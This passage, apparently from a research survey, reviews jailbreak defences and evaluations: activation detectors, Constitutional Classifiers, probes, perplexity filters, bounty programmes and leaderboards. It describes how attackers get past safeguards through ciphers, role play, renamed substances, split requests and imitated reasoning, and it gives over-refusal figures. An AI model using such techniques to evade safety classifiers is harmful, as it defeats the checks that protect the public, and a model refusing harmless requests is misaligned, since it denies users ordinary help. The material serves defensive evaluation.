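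These figures are high, but they come from existing attacks, and circuit breakers also did well against existing attacks at first. JBShield checks the activations for signs of harm and of jailbreaking, and its developers even reported 0% success for an adaptive version of GCG. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) points out that they neither described that attack in detail nor released the code. Ordinary GCG failed against JBShield, so the paper introduced an attack that lowers the refusal signal and both detection scores together. An attacker with the weights could try a similar attack on SafeProbing or on a classifier that reads activations.

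### Reasoning about the rules

Safety training can also cover the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, with its o1 models in December 2024. A model that can see the company's safety rules writes example answers whose reasoning refers to them, and a judge model filters the examples. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples without the rules in the prompt, so it has to learn the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge model that can see the rules. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas most of the methods above improve one at the expense of the other. Reasoning probably helps because the model can work out what a disguised request means before it starts to answer.

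But the reasoning is also text, and an attacker can imitate or steer it. H-CoT, a 2025 attack, adds text that imitates the reasoning a model writes once it has decided to help. Its developers reported that o1's refusal rate fell from about 98% to under 2%. The attack by Ye and colleagues that worked on the GPT-5 models exploited the same weakness. Another method in the survey by Mia and colleagues, Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, weakens refusals with a long stretch of harmless reasoning.

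A model's own reasoning can also lead it to comply. *Self-ReSET* (2026) made models continue from unsafe reasoning they had produced themselves. The table gives safety scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | After 50 tokens of unsafe reasoning | After 250 | After all of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| RECAP | 60.4 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
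| Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

RECAP, from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), starts some training answers with flawed reasoning and rewards the model for recovering. Self-ReSET trains the model to recover from its own mistakes. This test contains such mistakes, so the comparison favours Self-ReSET. Even so, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Self-ReSET's score fell from 74.8 after 50 tokens of reasoning to 39.7 after the full reasoning. Small models often fail to change course after reasoning at length towards helping.

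### Over-refusal

The easiest way to make a model safe is to have it refuse everything. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Researchers usually measure it with requests that resemble harmful ones, using tests such as XSTest, OR-Bench and OKTest. XSTest, for example, includes questions such as how to kill a computer process. Users rarely ask such borderline questions, so these tests overstate how often a model refuses harmless requests in daily use.

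How much a defence appears to damage a model's helpfulness depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote their own harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and found that Llama-3-8B trained with LAT still answered 99.8% of them. On XSTest, Hu and colleagues found that LAT reduced the share of answered requests from 66.0% to 44.4%. General knowledge scores hardly changed in either study, so a paper that reports only those scores can miss most of the damage.

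DAT has the same problem. On Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of the combined attacks from 100% to 18%, but it also reduced the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 74.8% to 46.4%. Circuit breakers don't appear to reduce the share of XSTest requests answered, but this isn't a fair test because their training data included XSTest.

Recovery training has had mixed effects on over-refusal. The recovery-trained Gemma in *Any-Depth Alignment* refused 12.8% of XSTest requests, slightly fewer than the original model's 14.0%. Having the model judge its own answers raised the rate to 20.6%. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* found that reset tokens increased over-refusal on XSTest. The original backtracking paper found no loss of helpfulness, but it measured helpfulness with MT-Bench.

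Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence by how much protection it adds to a model's existing safety training, and weigh that against the extra refusals and delay it causes. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the model would have refused most of the attacks without it.

### What frontier developers report using

Developers of the leading models publish only part of their training methods. OpenAI reports using deliberative alignment on its reasoning models, including gpt-oss. It also uses GPT-Red for adversarial training, mainly against prompt injection. Google reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned Gemini on automatically generated prompt injections. The published tests of LAT, circuit breakers and reset tokens mostly used models with 2 to 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on the largest models.

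## Filters and classifiers around the model

A provider can also leave the model as it is and check what goes in and what comes out.

### Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM

The first filters against automated jailbreaks targeted the gibberish that GCG produces. A perplexity filter uses a language model to calculate how improbable the wording of a prompt is. For a prompt of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) ]

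A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A string of unrelated tokens can have a perplexity in the thousands. But perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, so a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Adding 20 tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each to 480 tokens with a probability of 1/20 each raises the perplexity only from 20 to about 25, so a useful filter has to check short stretches of text separately.

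Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not what the user wants. Persuasive messages, role play and the prompts that PAIR and TAP write are fluent, so they pass a perplexity filter. Harmless prompts with code, a rare language or many typos can have high perplexity, so a stricter limit would block honest users and still miss the fluent attacks.

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that optimised strings often stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority, whether that is to refuse or to comply. With 11 copies, a GCG suffix that still works on 30% of altered copies would succeed about 8% of the time. But a persuasive message remains readable with a few typos. If it works on 90% of altered copies, it would succeed more than 99.9%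 of the time, so the vote would make it slightly more reliable.

With eleven copies, the model also has to generate eleven answers. Mia and colleagues point out that an agent may have to repeat such extra computation at every step, from planning to tool use.

### Guard models

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe according to a list of forbidden categories. It classifies text by its content, so it can flag a harmful request even when the request is fluent. It can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Checking the answer is useful because, however the request is worded, a useful answer normally has to contain the forbidden information.

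Wei and colleagues pointed out that a guard model still has to be capable enough to read a disguised request. Adaptive attacks can also defeat it, as Nasr and colleagues found with the detectors they tested.

Providers can combine several checks. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best in every case, but some combinations gave good protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. When they used several guards at the same stage, any one could block a message, which catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Two guards that each wrongly block a different 0.5% of harmless requests will together block 1%.

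### Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025 Anthropic published a system of guard models meant to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it from a "constitution", a written list of rules that name permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content on how to purify restricted chemicals.

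A model trained to be helpful, but without safety training, writes requests in all these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software makes more examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them into the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors, then fine-tune Claude models on all this data. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

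The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could slip past the second classifier, which sees only the output. That output classifier works while the model is writing. After every token k it estimates the probability p_k that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off when p_k passes a threshold. Its training loss is

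L = λ · L_text + Σ_k CE(y, p_k)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the estimate is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ sets its weight. During training, the researchers gradually replace p_k with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where the software can't take back a decision to stop.

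### The bounty programme and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively participated. The prize was up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine contained more than six answers at that level, often obtained by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that picked up points in the grading. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered.

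The prototype was far too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the model blocked 14% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts with safety training alone and 95.6% with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they caused about 19 more refusals (0.38 percentage points), an increase that was not statistically significant.

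Human attackers therefore spent their thousands of hours on a different system from the one with these low figures. A version of the low-refusal design that covered the prototype's full range of weapons refused about 1.74% of real traffic, much less than 44% but several times the headline figure.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model protected by the newer classifier design online for a week and challenged anyone to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The most successful approaches included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of dangerous substances with harmless terms.

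Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expertise could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally fix a weakness as soon as it saw one.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how far a partly successful jailbreak would get someone in a long project. In their rough model, an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6, a figure based on their most successful participant. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They caution that the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. An attacker who could use other sources to make up for a vague answer would do better.

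### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter pieces of a request through harmless text and have the model reassemble them, and attacks that disguise the answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Both kinds of attack worked because one classifier read only the input and the other only the output.

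Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate, as ciphers do. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions asked plainly, but 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It worked better in tests but took 50% more computation than the old pair. They therefore added a first classifier that uses less computation. It reads every exchange and passes about 10% on to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only add some computation.

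### Detectors on internal states

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, a small detector that reads activations the model has already computed. At each token t it takes the activations a_t from all layers and computes

z_t = W · a_t + b

where W and b are learned weights. A large z_t means that the exchange is probably harmful. In the researchers' worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

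Training the probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe's estimate for that shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

where z̄_t is the average of z over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the shared paragraph as safe without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The averaging prevents a single odd token from setting off the alarm.

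On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, only about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as good a result as for a full classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did raise more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The two detectors also tended to make different mistakes, so a combination beat either alone. In the final system, the probe reads everything and sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and the decision depends on

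z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs with paid attackers. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attackers' queries | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
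| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system is clearly cheaper, adding roughly 1% to the cost of running the model by Anthropic's estimate. Its gain in security is less certain because testers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce between three and four, but one or none would turn up about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

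Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions. None found one for the system with two classifiers in sequence either, but experts working outside the bounty programme later did, with a lot of effort. If a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreaks, that is therefore encouraging but far from conclusive evidence that none exist.

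Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38% and calls it an 87% drop. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, since the researchers' own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Anthropic also argues that internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output. That is plausible for a closed model, but the attack on JBShield suggests it isn't true when the attacker has the weights.

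OpenAI reports adding similar detectors with GPT-5.6, using classifiers on the model's activations to detect misuse in cybersecurity. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the system pauses an answer when these classifiers flag it and resumes it only if it passes a separate check. OpenAI also runs a fast classifier on every conversation to find those about biology or hacking. A reasoning model then checks whether the answers in those conversations break OpenAI's rules.

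### When harmful requests are rare

A classifier that is right more than 99% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

true alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the proportion of alarms that are real.

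Adding a second stage helps much more. For example, a first stage that uses little compute might catch 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. A second stage that uses more compute would then check only the flagged requests, confirming 96% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
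| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single classifier | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| First stage alone | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Both stages | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The two stages together catch as many harmful requests as the single classifier, with a tenth of the false alarms, and the second, more compute-intensive classifier reads only about 5% of the traffic. Anthropic's system runs at similar rates. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, including any requests that really were harmful.

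The second stage helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same toxicology homework as a weapons project, the second check doesn't correct the error. The probe and the classifier tend to give different results on hard cases, which makes them useful together.

Error rates that seem low in a research paper can be impractical at this scale. Kadali and Papalexakis built a defence that skips the model layers where jailbreaks stand out most. On a Llama 3.1 8B model whose refusals had already been removed, it stopped 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. At that rate, a service would disrupt about 60,000 of every million harmless requests.

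### Accounts, patches and vetted access

Most alarms are false, so a provider can't ban everyone who sets one off. Repeated alarms are better evidence of misuse. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests, a user who sends 200 of them has about an 8% chance of at least three false alarms. At 0.05%, the chance is about 1 in 6,500. But false alarms are not spread evenly over users. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions, so an honest chemist could set off several false alarms in a week.

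Account bans limit the repeated attempts that many attacks depend on. If a classifier flags 95% of an attacker's messages and the provider closes an account at the tenth flag, the attacker gets ten or eleven attempts per account. By comparison, participants in Anthropic's public challenge averaged almost 900 chats each. An attacker can open new accounts, but each takes time and may require a phone number or a payment card.

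OpenAI applies stricter safeguards, short of a ban, to accounts it considers higher-risk. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for the users of those accounts.

A provider that finds a new jailbreak can also retrain its classifiers within days, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report on Fable 5. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report jailbreaks before someone uses them for harm. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme and $55,000 in the public challenge. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. It also spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

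Strict classifiers especially hinder security researchers, whose legitimate work closely resembles an attack. Some companies give these users a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialised model completed 95% of a set of test requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards. Offering two versions lets a company keep the public one strict, but its defence then also depends on checking who gets the other, since a stolen account could be more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak.

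### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By late 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. AISI compares two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes to break with a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and to more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

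Progress was uneven, however. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Providers concentrate their strongest classifiers on biology, and AISI thinks blocking is also easier there because fewer requests have a harmless purpose. Open-weight models, whose users can switch off any classifier, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

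More capable models were not reliably safer. In results from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. AISI concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

These times are for specialists, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Its testers may also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models without some of the usual guardrails, and access to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. Automated attacks on classifier-protected systems have also succeeded, including one that AISI announced in February 2026.

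A later test suggests that cybersecurity safeguards had become harder to break but could still be bypassed within hours. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version stopped the attack.

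## How jailbreaks are graded and how well current systems hold

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts take to break them. Most papers report an attack success rate instead, which depends on how the researchers ran the test as well as on the model.

### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

Researchers testing jailbreaks choose which requests to use, how many tries to allow, who judges the answers and how harmful an answer must be to count. Any of these choices can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. For example, Zeng and colleagues reported a 92% success rate for persuasive messages on GPT-4, with up to 400 attempts per request, while Franco measured 3.0% for a persuasive message on Claude Opus 4.8, using a strict panel of judges. Because the methods differ, the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much harder Opus 4.8 is to persuade.

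The choice of test requests matters because a request that states a harmful motive is easy to refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. That person could hide the motive by asking only how to get a gun. A test made up of openly malicious requests can therefore make a model look safer than it is against attackers who hide their purpose.

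The judges differ just as much. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules researchers used to score several well-known attacks, including GCG, the DAN prompts, I-FSJ (which uses examples of compliance), GPTFuzzer (which mutates existing jailbreaks) and CodeAttack (which disguises requests as code).

| Attack | What counts as a success | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | No standard refusal phrase | List of keywords |
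| I-FSJ | No refusal phrase, and a breach of Meta's safety policy | List of keywords, then Llama Guard |
| GPTFuzzer | A response that fits the jailbreak prompt | Small trained classifier |
| DAN | A direct reply to the harmful question | Language model |
| CodeAttack | A breach of OpenAI's usage policy | Language model, on a scale from 1 to 5 |

These rules can give opposite results for the same answer. A keyword list counts an apology followed by complete instructions as a refusal, and an enthusiastic story with no usable detail as a successful jailbreak.

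MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, avoids some of these problems by scoring each model's safety with and without jailbreaks. It calls the difference the resilience gap. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) also published a classification of single-message attacks that puts each attack in exactly one category, so that different laboratories can label and repeat the same tests.

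### Answers that comply but don't help

A jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, gives such answers less credit. A judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refusal) · (specificity + convincingness) / 2

StrongREJECT rates refusal as 1 or 0, and specificity and convincingness from 0 to 1. A vague but fairly plausible answer might get 0.1 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness, which average to a score of 0.3. A yes-or-no judge could count the same answer as a full success. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether instructions would work, because a wrong answer can be both specific and convincing.

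Huang and colleagues see another weakness. Jailbreaks often add irrelevant material to an answer, such as the plot of a story, and this can distort a judge's ratings. Their method, JailMeter, removes the irrelevant material first. One language-model agent splits the answer into chunks, and a second selects those that bear on the original question. Two more agents rate the selection's relevance and conciseness from 0 to 1, which gives

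quality = relevance − β · (1 − conciseness)

where β sets the penalty for leftover material. If β is 0.5, a selection with relevance 0.9 and conciseness 0.4 scores 0.6. Trimming it until conciseness reaches 0.8, without losing relevance, raises the score to 0.8. The second agent keeps revising its selection until the score stops rising or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A fifth agent then decides whether the selected chunks fully answer the question. A person can check the verdict by reading those chunks.

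Huang and colleagues tested JailMeter on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after discarding obvious refusals. It agreed with the human labels on 321 of them (97.27%), and existing methods did substantially worse. However, the comparison favours JailMeter because the labels follow its definition of success, a complete and on-topic answer. Some of the other methods test for something else, such as a breach of a safety policy. JailMeter also doesn't check whether a complete answer is true.

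To measure how accurately jailbroken models answer, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. They called the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax". Huang and colleagues object that such questions may not resemble real malicious requests.

Even Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% of its score on average, so Timm and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they cite Zhu and colleagues' work as evidence that this loss in performance disappears as models improve.

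### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, uses the same attacks, requests and judges for every model, which avoids many of the problems of comparison. It covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources. Twenty-three of them carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a technical document. The others add elements such as a persona, a code, a fake conversation history or a follow-up message.

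The techniques can form over 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. Each combination then had to pass three rounds in a domain:

1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests.
2. It had to work on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. It had to work on at least 54 of the domain's full set of 72, or 75%.

A combination that passed all three rounds in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

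| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the expert chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert and random search had the most success in the same domains, so the expert mainly exploited weaknesses that random search could also find.

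A developer can evidently fix one domain and leave others open. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but the full report contradicts this, since it found no universal jailbreak for biology.

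The dollar figures depend heavily on the method of calculation. The average in the table divides the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The last factor corrects for successful combinations that are nearly the same. The attacker first tries each combination on 8 requests, then tests those that pass on up to 103 in total. If a tenth of combinations pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination.

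By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. The claim that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true only of the simple average. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the launch post gives $24, while this estimate gives $206. The models rank in the same order under both methods.

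For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues could only calculate a lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak, because 1,000 random combinations of techniques all failed. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the true share is probably lower, which they convert into a cost of at least $14,200. The limit applies only to random search through this pool of techniques, and a different kind of attack could be much cheaper.

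### How much the leaderboard misses

The automated judge was strict. When people labelled 600 answers, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If a jailbreak truly works on a share s of requests, and these error rates apply to it, the measured success rate is

0.764 · s + 0.023 · (1 − s)

The jailbreak would then have to work on 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the clearest jailbreaks, because otherwise Grok 4.5 would be unlikely to have so many. Still, the threshold is harder to reach than it looks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

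Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros for the strongest models, though. The human check included 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of those models, and found no real jailbreaks. The judge had wrongly flagged two of the GPT-5.5 answers, so relying on it alone would have produced a false 2% success rate against that model.

A bigger limitation is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out methods such as GCG and PAIR, which adjust an attack based on the target's responses, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but AISI's experts had developed one for cyber requests in six hours. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times after that, so the two teams may have tested different versions, but an expert who can adapt an attack is still a harder test than 1,500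 fixed combinations.

The automated attacks in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) also adapted to the target, and the best of them got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 5% of requests. Franco concluded that the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's result because Franco counted any request that an attack eventually got answered, whereas FAR.AI looked for one method that works on three-quarters of a domain.

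The ranking also reflects only one point in time. In a separate index by the security company F5 (2026), Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh. F5's test covers common attacks, including prompt injection, and the leading scores are close together. The change mainly shows that a developer at the bottom of a table can improve quickly.

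### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers many more models than FAR.AI does, and newer ones. Gray Swan, a security company, tests whether jailbreaks can get help with chemical or biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt may be one message or a longer conversation. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and gathers attacks from public competitions. By early December 2026 it had results for 54 models in each domain. The newest are from November:

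| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

These rates look low partly because each attack gets only one attempt. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Small differences between rates also mean little if Gray Swan's judge raises as many false alarms as FAR.AI's. Such errors could easily explain the gap between the two OpenAI models, but not as easily the gap between them and Gemini 4 Neon.

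Gray Swan's latest public competition ran from November 16 to 27. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures depend on the participants' skill and persistence, so they aren't comparable with the rates in the table, even though both come from Gray Swan.

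### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage a jailbreak could do. The potential damage was the main point of disagreement in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the restriction was an export control from the Department of Commerce. It applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including, Anthropic noted, the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

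The administration cited national security, and Fortune (2026) reports that it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models for malicious use. This fear has some basis. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so anyone who fully bypassed its safeguards would have those abilities. Three days after the release, officials may not have known how much further the Amazon technique could go.

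Anthropic replied that the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. It reports that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could also write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The company therefore described the episode as routine defensive work within its classifiers' safety margin.

The exploit code makes that description less convincing. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, with exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which it intends to stop. Finding flaws that other models can also find was in a lower-risk category. By the company's own rules, then, part of what Amazon obtained may have been outside the safety margin. The comparison with other models is a better argument because it concerns what an attacker gained, regardless of category, but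 it comes from Anthropic's own tests.

On June 26 the government partly relaxed the order, allowing Mythos 5 to return to a group of US organisations, which Fortune describes as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Decoder notes that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding, and that users had already complained about the first version.

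The Commerce Department imposed the controls, but Anthropic says that researchers from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

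Neither side could reasonably expect a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic calls this "probably impossible", and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes jailbreaks as a problem that "will never be fully solved". If a single jailbreak were enough to justify a ban, the government would have to ban every model, so it needs a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* observed that the end of the controls left open how anyone would assess the next jailbreak.

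### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to outside researchers' reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so researchers with fewer contacts probably have a harder time.

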